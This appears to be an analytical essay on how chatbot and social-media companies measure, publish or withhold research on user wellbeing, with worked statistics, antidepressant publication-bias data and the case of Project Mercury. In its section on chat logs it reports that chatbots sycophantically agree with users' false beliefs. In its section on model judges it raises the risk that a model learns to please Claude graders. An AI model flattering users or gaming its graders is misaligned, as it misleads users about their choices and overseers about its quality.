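| Anthropic, June 2025 | Emotional or psychological purpose | Conversations | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
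| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | Users in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Emotional reliance | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Severe reality distortion | Conversations | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Personal guidance | Conversations, after filtering for unique users | 6% |
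| OpenAI's internal document, reported in November 2026 | Life advice | Conversations | 15% |

The 1.9% and 15% figures differ in unit, category and date, so the gap between them does not prove that OpenAI published a false number.

The unit alone could explain a lot. Suppose 100 people each have one conversation of ten messages, which makes 1,000 messages. Fifteen of them ask for life advice at some point, mostly in a single message, and together they send 19 such messages. Life advice then makes up 1.9% of messages and appears in 15% of conversations. (The example is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its logs look like this.)

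The categories are also different. "Life advice" could include a question about whether to change jobs, which has little to do with relationships or personal reflection. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on the September 2025 study, reports that the most common category was "practical guidance", at 28.3% of messages. Some questions about how to live may have ended up there. In Signals, a later series of reports, OpenAI sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". Requests for advice on a divorce and for the boiling point of water would both count as "asking", so these reports are little use for measuring personal advice.

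The published study covered messages up to the middle of 2025, and the internal document became public more than a year later. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the number of messages unrelated to work grew about eightfold, while work messages slightly more than tripled.

Even with these explanations, the 15% figure would have given the public a better idea of how often ChatGPT acts as an adviser, because people make decisions after whole conversations, and one message about a marriage can matter more than nine about a spreadsheet. Reporting by message is still useful for things such as estimating computing costs.

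The choice of unit can also make a good use look large and a bad one look small. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on health care, with a number of people in the headline and a share of messages (more than 5%) in the text. For users in crisis, OpenAI gave percentages but not the number of people. One contrast like this could be accidental, but the figures need to be in the same unit before they can be compared.

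Journalists can confuse the units too. Faisal describes Anthropic's 6% as a share of users and attributes it to the study of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The figure is a share of conversations and comes from the later study of personal guidance.

### From conversations to people

Readers cannot work out how many people are affected from a rate per conversation alone. They also need to know how many conversations each person has and whether the problem keeps happening to the same people.

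Suppose a million people each have five conversations a week with a chatbot, or 260 a year, and that severe reality distortion occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, as Anthropic found. Together they have 260 million conversations a year, of which 200,000 involve severe reality distortion. If every conversation carries the same risk, the probability that a given user has at least one such conversation in a year is:

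1 − (1 − 1/1,300)²⁶⁰ ≈ 18%

That is nearly one user in five, which sounds far more alarming than 1 in 1,300. But the risk probably varies between users. The table shows how many people would be affected if the same 200,000 conversations were concentrated among fewer users.

| How the severe conversations are spread | People affected in a year | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has more than one | 200,000 | 20% |
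| At random | About 181,000 | 18% |
| Each affected person has 10 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Each affected person has 100 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The lower rows are probably closer to the truth. Anthropic reports that these patterns most often involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions, and OpenAI found emotional use concentrated in a small group. A smaller number of people is not necessarily better, because the 2,000 people in the last row each have 100 conversations in which a chatbot severely distorts their view of reality, and some of them may be in serious danger.

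Anthropic could replace this guesswork with a count by linking conversations from the same user. Its published study did not, partly because Anthropic's privacy protections and limited storage of conversations make linking harder. The study suggests studying users over time to develop better safeguards.

OpenAI's crisis figures count people, but only within a single week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure would match the weekly one, 0.15%, but if different people did so each week, it would be close to 8%. The yearly figure is probably somewhere in between, because some crises pass quickly and others last for months.

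In an article about OpenAI's research, Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate covers a full year and includes people who disclosed such thoughts only in a survey. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% counts only people who revealed suicidal plans or intentions to ChatGPT in a single week. Comparing the two figures therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are better or worse off than other people, let alone whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress.

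### When a company's model judges its own conversations

In Anthropic's two 2026 studies, Claude Opus 4.5 classified conversations by whether they could distort people's beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified sycophancy and requests for guidance. Using a language model protects privacy, and a capable one may also be more consistent than a tired human reader.

The judge may share the chatbot's blind spots. Suppose a company has trained its models to treat warm agreement as good support. The chatbot will agree too readily with a user who says that their partner is manipulative, and the judge may rate the reply as kind and balanced. The study would then miss the fault. A judge could also be harsher than most people, so the error need not favour the company.

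The problem gets worse if a company uses similar judges to train a model and to test it. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of answers to invented situations, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's principles. Anthropic later reported that the sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. The improvement may well be real, but some of it could come from the model learning to write answers that Claude graders score highly. Only a different kind of judge, such as a panel of people, could rule that out. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the change came from the new training data.

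Classifier errors matter most when the event being counted is rare. Suppose severe reality distortion occurs in 1 in 2,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it will find 450 of the 500 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a reported rate of about 1 in 690. The classifier labels about 99.9% of conversations correctly, yet the rate it reports is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the cases it flags are false alarms. A classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would report a rate of 1 in 4,000.

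Long conversations can cause a similar error. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the researchers counted a conversation as emotional if a classifier flagged any message in it. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of being wrongly counted as emotional, and a 100-message conversation has about a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this rule could make them look more emotional than they are.

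Phang and colleagues tested a correction that estimates how often a conversation would still count if the researchers looked at only a few of its messages. For a conversation with N messages, of which m triggered the classifier, the score for a random selection of K messages is:

1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. If one message in a 100-message conversation triggers the classifier and the researchers look at ten, the conversation scores 0.1, while the simpler rule would score it 1. With the correction, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower, but the pattern was similar. The paper's main results use the simpler rule, which, if anything, overstates the emotional use that OpenAI might have wanted to play down.

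Companies can check a classifier by having people label some of the same conversations. Anthropic compared its 2026 classifiers with human judgements, and OpenAI tested its classifiers on a small set of internal examples. OpenAI also found that survey respondents who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers measured something real. That comparison covered only about 400 people, who had chosen to answer the survey.

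Unclear categories limit the accuracy of human checks as well as classifiers. In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that people struggled to sort conversations cleanly into its categories, because advice about a romantic relationship can look much like companionship.

OpenAI published its classifier questions, so outsiders can criticize the wording or try the questions on other conversations, but they cannot check whether the answers were right for the conversations in the study. Anthropic has let a few outside teams run analyses on its own system, but most researchers still have only the company's count. A useful minimum would be for a company to publish its classifier's false positive and false negative rates for each category, and to repeat the count with a rival company's model.

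### What chat logs leave out

Even a perfect classifier would only describe what people and chatbots write to each other. If a user stops writing after a conversation about suicide, they may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died, and the log looks the same in each case. None of these usage-log studies followed people's lives outside the chat.

Anthropic describes most of its findings as a potential for harm, but it also found some conversations in which people appeared to have acted on Claude's influence. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it. The count of such cases is probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell Claude.

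Without follow-up, researchers may use what people express during a conversation as a sign of how it affected them. In 2025, Anthropic used software to compare the feelings people expressed in their first three messages with those in their last three. Their messages tended to become slightly more positive, and Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. It also noted that the shift may only reflect people describing a problem first and discussing it in more neutral language later.

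Feeling better is an especially poor measure of benefit when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks he has made a great scientific discovery may be delighted when Claude agrees, and that conversation would count as a success in a study that measures mood.

Anthropic's later study found evidence of this problem in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users can give Claude's replies. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. When people appeared to have acted on distorted values or on Claude's instructions, their ratings fell below the usual level. But people who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favourably.

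Users who leave ratings are not typical, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The finding is still a strong reason not to use satisfaction as the primary outcome in a wellbeing study. A company that used it could count some of its chatbot's most harmful conversations among its best. Training the chatbot on those ratings could make the problem worse.

Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance from Claude. The interviews could show whether someone left a job, ended a relationship or sought medical help, and whether they still thought the advice was good. Researchers would also need to interview similar people who had asked a friend or nobody, since people who ask for advice about a failing marriage often separate no matter who advises them.

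## What is published, withheld or softened

After a study is finished, its funder can still withhold the result or describe it too favourably. Publication bias is the tendency for some results to be published more often than others, and spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data support. Publication bias is hard to measure because researchers have to find unpublished results. They have done this most thoroughly for antidepressants, because a government agency held records of the trials.

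### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compares accounts of 74 trials in medical journals with those in the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. The trials tested 12 antidepressants against a placebo in 12,564 patients.

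The FDA had judged each trial on the primary outcome named in advance. It considered 38 trials positive and 24 negative. It put the other 12 in between, in some cases because the drug had failed on the primary outcome but done well on several others. Turner's team searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the drug's maker when they could not find one.

| FDA's view of the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive when the FDA disagreed | No article found | Total |
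|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| All trials | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported results that favoured the drug. In the FDA's files, the figure was 51%. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

The 11 trials in the third column had negative results but were published as positive. In each trial, the drug did not significantly outperform the placebo on the planned primary outcome, and the article presented another result as the main one. Two of the articles mentioned the planned outcome less prominently. The other nine left it out, so their readers could not tell that the trial had failed on it.

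Turner and colleagues also calculated how much larger the drugs' benefit looked in the journals than in the FDA's data. In the FDA's data, patients on a drug did better than patients on a placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. In the journals, the average was 0.41, about a third higher. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by between 11% and 69%.

According to the FDA's data, the average benefit was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41. If companies had been required to publish every trial but could still choose which outcome to highlight, only a little more than half of the exaggeration would have been removed.

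The antidepressants still worked better than a placebo on average. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no independently funded trials for comparison, so their study shows how much company research can go unpublished, but not whether universities publish more of theirs.

### Newer antidepressants

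*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2008 article, covered 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive, and seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative. For the older drugs, the follow-up gives the share of negative trials published as negative as 11%, though the numbers in the 2008 article work out to 8%.

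The benefit of the newer drugs was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. The exaggeration had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, but the benefit was also smaller, so the exaggeration fell only from about 32% to 21% of the FDA figure.

The record also varied widely between drugs. The makers of vortioxetine ran four negative trials, and all four appeared in journals as negative. Vilazodone had two positive trials, which both appeared in journals, and five negative ones, which did not, so a doctor who looked up the drug would have found only successes. An industry's average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular company publishes its bad results.

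### Why nobody can make the same count for chatbots

Turner's method depended on a legal requirement. A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in support of an application, along with its plan for analysing the data. It must later report the results according to that plan and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. Outsiders can also obtain the files. Turner's team got the reviews of eight older drugs from colleagues who had used freedom-of-information requests, and found those of the other four on the FDA's website.

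A general-purpose chatbot does not need this kind of approval. OpenAI can release a new version of ChatGPT without giving a regulator a list of its studies of users' loneliness. It can also start and abandon such a study without any outsider knowing, so people who read a company's published studies cannot tell how many others it ran.

This matters even if every published study is honest. In the invented example used earlier, a good study of a harmful chatbot has a 30% chance of wrongly reporting no harm. A reader who starts at a 50% probability of harm should go down to 25% after one such report. Now suppose that the company runs five studies, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes a single reassuring one if it has any. The probability that a harmful chatbot produces at least one reassuring study is:

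1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A harmless chatbot would almost always produce at least one study that finds no harm, but a harmful one usually would too. The published report should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the probability of harm only from 50% to about 45%. A reader who knew that the other four studies had found harm would instead conclude that the chatbot is almost certainly harmful.

### Halted studies and contracts in food research

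Some food companies and trade groups have stopped studies, or reserved the right to stop them, before there was anything to publish. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* reconstructs one case from internal documents. In 1967 the Sugar Research Foundation, the trade group that had paid for the Harvard review of diet and heart disease, began funding Project 259, an experiment on rats at the University of Birmingham.

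In the experiment, rats without gut bacteria that ate a high-sugar diet had lower levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than ordinary rats on a basic diet. This suggested to the foundation that gut bacteria help sugar raise triglycerides. Another comparison suggested that rats fed sugar might have more of an enzyme than rats fed starch. Earlier research had linked this enzyme to bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project in 1971 without publishing the results.

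These findings fell far short of proving that sugar harms people. In the triglyceride comparison, the two groups of rats differed in both diet and bacteria, and the cancer link was indirect. The Sugar Association, which represents the industry today, has said that the study was late and over budget. Even if that is true, the foundation could still have published what it had.

Coca-Cola's research contracts show how a company can keep the option to withhold or soften findings. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) draws on 87,013 pages of documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, including five of the company's research agreements. The agreements were with Louisiana State University and the universities of South Carolina, Toronto and Washington, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Coca-Cola did not control the day-to-day research, but it could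 receive updates, comment on findings before publication and end a study early. According to a University of Cambridge statement, it could end a study without giving a reason and keep the data.

Coca-Cola told the BMJ (2019) that it has no right to prevent the publication of results and does not make funding depend on them. Both statements can be true even if the company ends a study before it has results to publish. Matthews reports in *Academics 'should upload research contracts alongside papers'* that the company also pointed out the investigation had found "no evidence" of it pulling projects to suppress bad results. That is a fair point, but such evidence is hard to find when a contract lets the company end a study without giving a reason.

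A company's power to end a study it funds can affect the research even if the company never uses it. A scientist whose staff depend on the next payment may avoid a measurement likely to upset the funder. Readers judging a company-funded study therefore need to see the contract as well as the funding statement.

### Project Mercury

For social media, the closest thing to the FDA's files has been the evidence companies must hand over in lawsuits. Much of what is known about Project Mercury, a Meta study of people who stopped using Facebook, comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts suing the company. The districts' lawyers chose which documents to quote, so the brief is much less neutral than a regulator's file.

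According to the brief, Meta designed the study in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. The researchers planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as normal. They would combine surveys with data from the apps and from participants' phones. Internal documents described the design as "of much higher quality" than outside research.

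In Meta's initial pilot study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). The brief doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had influenced participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, questioned whether the company could claim that the coverage explained the whole effect. A researcher wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results private and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that had known cigarettes were harmful.

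Meta disputes the districts' account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). LegalReader reports that Stone also said the pilot had failed to overcome expectation effects. In other words, people who already believed that Facebook was bad for them may have felt better because they expected to.

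Expectation effects are a problem in studies that cannot be blinded, and a pilot is meant to find such flaws before the company pays for the full study. But Meta could have investigated further, for example by asking participants beforehand whether they thought Facebook harmed them. If those who thought it harmless also felt better after a week away, expectations would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

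Later research suggests that the pilot's result was probably in the right direction. Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran a much larger experiment. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a self-reported index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. That is about a fifth of the benefit of the older antidepressants in the FDA's files. Participants' expectations could have influenced this result too.

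The larger experiment also complicates the accusation against Meta, because the company took part in research that produced unwelcome results, and those results became public, though only in 2025, more than four years after the election. Stopping Project Mercury after a disappointing pilot is easier to defend than keeping the pilot secret, since Meta could have published it with a warning about expectations.

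The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered no. Project Mercury does not show whether that answer was false, because the pilot tested a break from Facebook and the senators asked about teenage girls. Other documents in the brief are harder to reconcile with Meta's answer, including a 2017 list of "known negative effects" on teenagers that mentioned increased anxiety.

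The court cases of 2026 have not resolved the dispute over Project Mercury. In March, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in cases about harm to young users more broadly (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A further trial opened in Oakland in August with testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, who said the company put user numbers ahead of child safety measures (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Meta reached a settlement that month, but it does not establish what happened to the study either.

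A federal judge has come closest to addressing the general question of whether Meta's public statements matched its research. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in June, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to end a case by 29 states before trial. The judge compared internal documents describing some users as addicted with public statements such as the head of Instagram's 2021 testimony to Congress that he did not believe research suggested the company's products were addictive. Meta argues that the science is uncertain and that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis. The judge found that a jury could reasonably conclude that Meta's statements were untrue, but did not decide whether they were.

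### Softer versions of Meta's findings

The school districts' brief also describes research that Meta published in a milder form. In 2018 the company surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users about problematic use, meaning use that felt out of control and harmed their sleep, relationships or work. An email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put mild problematic use at 55% of users and severe problematic use at 3.1%. Meta's published paper gave 3.1% as "an upper bound" for problematic use in the United States.

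It may be reasonable to leave out mild cases, but calling the figure an upper bound implies that the true number is no higher. A year later, Meta used revised questions in a survey of 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, but the public could not make even a rough comparison because, according to the brief, Meta never released the second result.

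The best-known leak of Meta's research came in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen gave internal studies of Instagram to Congress and the press. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another, 32% of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies thought Instagram made them feel worse. If half of all teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, this narrower finding would apply to about one in six.

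Meta responded by releasing the slides with critical notes. Some of its caution was justified, since a survey in which teenagers blame Instagram does not prove that Instagram is the cause. But the researchers felt the company was discrediting them to protect itself. One said the notes made it sound as though she had been guessing. A company that attacks its own research after a leak makes it harder for the public to trust the research it publishes voluntarily.

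In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had accused Meta's lawyers of screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in virtual reality. Two researchers said a manager had ordered the deletion of evidence from an interview in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on topics such as youth safety since 2022. That figure does not show how many studies the lawyers blocked or edited.

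### OpenAI's research on jobs

The most detailed public accusation of this kind against an AI company concerns jobs, not wellbeing. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. According to Wired, an executive later told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems, not just publish research about them.

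OpenAI disputed this account and said that its economists rigorously study both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. Wired relied partly on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check what the team would otherwise have published. Cunningham's complaint is still worth taking seriously because he knew the work first-hand.

The accusation is only indirect evidence about wellbeing research, which involves different teams and pressures. A forecast of job losses could turn politicians against the whole industry, while a finding that ChatGPT makes people lonelier could help someone sue OpenAI itself. That legal risk may make a company more cautious about publishing research on wellbeing than on jobs.

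No public account of an AI company halting or burying a wellbeing study appears to be as detailed as the one about Project Mercury. OpenAI had an internal figure of 15% for life advice that the public had not seen, but this does not show that anyone blocked a study. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published wellbeing results that made them look bad.

This is mildly reassuring, but it is too early to conclude much from the lack of evidence. About five years passed between Project Mercury's pilot and the court filing that described it, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. The lawsuits that US states brought against OpenAI in late 2026 may eventually reveal internal research, if any exists.

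### Does honesty get punished?

Publishing research can get companies into trouble, which gives them a reasonable excuse for keeping it private. The usual example is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative ones. Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote posts with about one fewer positive word per thousand.

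Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion angered many people because the company had tried to influence users' emotions without their knowing agreement. The journal added a note expressing concern about consent, and regulators received complaints. Technology companies routinely test product changes on users without telling them, and Facebook would probably have avoided the scandal if it had not published the result.

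The Facebook case is limited evidence about unwelcome findings, because critics mainly objected to how the company had treated its users, and the effect it reported was tiny. A company can avoid most of that criticism by asking for participants' consent first. OpenAI and MIT did so in their 2025 trial, which won OpenAI praise despite its unwelcome findings.

The reaction to the Instagram leak supports the companies' argument better. A senior Meta data analyst told a jury in Tennessee that the company should not release its user research because the leak had shown how people can misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The "one in three" slide supports his claim. Fear of leaks can also affect researchers' work. One Meta employee disliked a catchy acronym for a 2023 study of teenagers because it would make the study sound more interesting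 if it leaked.

Secrecy also contributed to the damage. If Meta had published the Instagram studies with the full questions and a clear account of their limits, the press could still have misread them, but it could not have reported that the company had hidden them. Withholding research protects a company only if the research stays private, and large companies have many employees who might leak it and many opponents who might sue.

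If publishing always hurts a company, that explains the bias in the public record but doesn't reduce it. A company that fears bad headlines will hold back its most alarming studies first. Readers should therefore be more sceptical of a company's reassuring results if they believe it would have been punished for publishing worse ones.

Companies that publish such figures also draw criticism that less open rivals avoid. OpenAI drew attention to itself by estimating what share of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, while a rival that never made such an estimate gave reporters no percentage to convert into a number of people. Journalists and politicians could reduce this problem by asking every large chatbot company for the same figures and treating a refusal as seriously as a bad number. They could also watch for figures that disappear. If a company reports the share of users who seem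 emotionally reliant on its chatbot for three years and then stops, readers have good reason to suspect that the number got worse.

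## Registration and registered reports

Outsiders can't notice that a study is missing unless they knew it existed. Registration makes this possible because researchers announce a study before they know its result. Medical journals have required it for two decades, and psychologists have developed a stricter form, the registered report, in which a journal accepts a paper before anyone has collected the data. In Oostrom's analysis of drug trials, the advantage of sponsored drugs almost disappeared when trials were preregistered, so registration might also make AI companies' studies more reliable.

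### A registry, a plan and a registered report

A trial registry is a public list of studies. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Each entry gives a trial's purpose, design, primary and secondary outcomes, and who can take part. Anyone who sees an entry can later ask what happened to the trial.

A preregistration is a dated plan for one study. It can go into more detail than a registry entry, for example on the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Nobody has to approve it, so a company can preregister a trial with a useless comparator.

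A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts on its plan. It goes through five steps, which protect against different kinds of bias:

1. The researchers send the journal their introduction, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. They can no longer invent a hypothesis to fit the results.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan. They can ask for a fairer comparator, a longer trial or more participants, so this step is the main protection against a design that favours the funder.
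3. The journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Editors call this in-principle acceptance. It prevents the journal from turning down a dull or unwelcome finding.
4. The researchers run the study and report the outcomes they named, which prevents outcome switching. They can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.
5. Reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. They cannot reject it because of its results, but they can object to spin.

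The journal's promise to publish the study whatever the results does not bind the researchers, so a company could still end the study or withdraw the paper. If the accepted plan is public, outsiders can at least see that the paper never appeared.

### How medicine made registration compulsory

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would make registration a condition of publication. If a trial began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, its researchers had to register it before the first patient joined.

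AI companies are under less pressure to register their studies, because they don't need a medical journal to reach the public. OpenAI and Anthropic often publish research on their own websites, where no editor can require registration.

Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that its results will appear. Since 2007, US law has required many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that, of about 4,200 trials with results due under the law, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. Companies had a better record than universities. The government had not yet fined anyone, although it could have fined offenders more than $10,000 a day.

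Even so, anyone could count the missing results, which is impossible for AI companies' studies of their users.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

Evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

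Outcome switching could explain much of the fall. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Tougher comparators are an unlikely cause, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Better ordinary heart care is harder to rule out, since it leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones.

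Later trials may have chosen harder tests, but that doesn't seem to explain the fall in success rates. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an indirect primary outcome, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But the fall is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, where about seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

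The dates in the same tables weaken the case for registration even more. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers could not have registered there before starting. They may still have registered before seeing any results, but the study does not show what happens when researchers have to register before a trial begins.

Null results are also common in very large trials generally. According to *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The later group had only 25 trials, so although 8% of them succeeded, the long-run success rate could be as high as about 26%. The later heart trials may therefore have been fairly ordinary, while the earlier success rate of 57% looks suspicious.

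Registration probably contributed to the decline, given how many registered trials had another significant result that researchers could have presented as the main finding. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, and their study cannot show how much it contributed.

Company money did not prevent null results in these trials. Companies had helped pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied the drugs, and 21 of those 23 found no significant benefit. A public agency was overseeing the research, so this fits the earlier evidence that a funder's control matters more than its money.

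### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% found support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

Arithmetic suggests that 96% is too high to be an honest rate of positive results. Suppose half of psychologists' hypotheses are true, and their studies report an effect 80% of the time when it exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Then 42.5% of studies should have positive results, which is close to the figure for registered reports. To reach 96%, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to confirm it.

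The comparison may still exaggerate what the format does, because researchers chose which kind of paper to write. Some use registered reports to repeat a famous experiment they doubt, or to test a risky idea because they fear a journal would otherwise reject the paper if the idea failed. Those hypotheses would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues call reduced publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible factor in the gap, without treating it as the only one. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

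This evidence is also difficult to apply to AI companies. Psychologists usually want a positive result, and registered reports protect readers from false positives, but a company studying whether its chatbot harms people usually wants a null result. It could get one by registering a trial too small to detect harm, following the plan perfectly and publishing in a respected journal. Registered reports help only if reviewers insist on a trial large enough to detect the harm.

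### What the MIT and OpenAI researchers planned

The MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT shows what an ordinary preregistration can achieve. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that they filed a plan on the preregistration website AsPredicted. It contained two questions: whether the trial's four outcomes would differ between the three versions of ChatGPT, and whether they would differ between the three kinds of conversation.

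The researchers reported on both questions and all four outcomes, so there is no sign that they hid an inconvenient measure. They also added analyses, including some on how users' results related to their attachment to other people and their trust in the chatbot. OpenAI's announcement noted that these added findings could not establish cause and effect.

But the answers to the two planned questions changed. In March 2025 the researchers reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged daily use, and that the type of conversation also mattered. A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from either the version of ChatGPT or the type of conversation.

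Both versions describe the same 981 people, so the difference must come from how the researchers analysed or interpreted the data. The apparent effects of voice and topic are therefore much less certain than the first version suggested. The revised result also does not prove that all versions of ChatGPT are equally safe, since the trial could have missed small differences.

Having four main outcomes made unstable results more likely. Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of assigned topic with open conversation, on each outcome makes 16 tests. If the tests were unrelated and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56%. The real figure would be lower because the outcomes overlap, but a plan like this needs to state in advance how the researchers will correct for the number of tests.

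The best-known finding, a correlation between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, did not answer either of the planned questions. Fortune (2025) drew on it to open an article on the research with the possibility that ChatGPT was making its most loyal users lonelier. The correlation is still in the revised paper. The finding was unwelcome to OpenAI, so the company's interests are a poor explanation for the attention it received.

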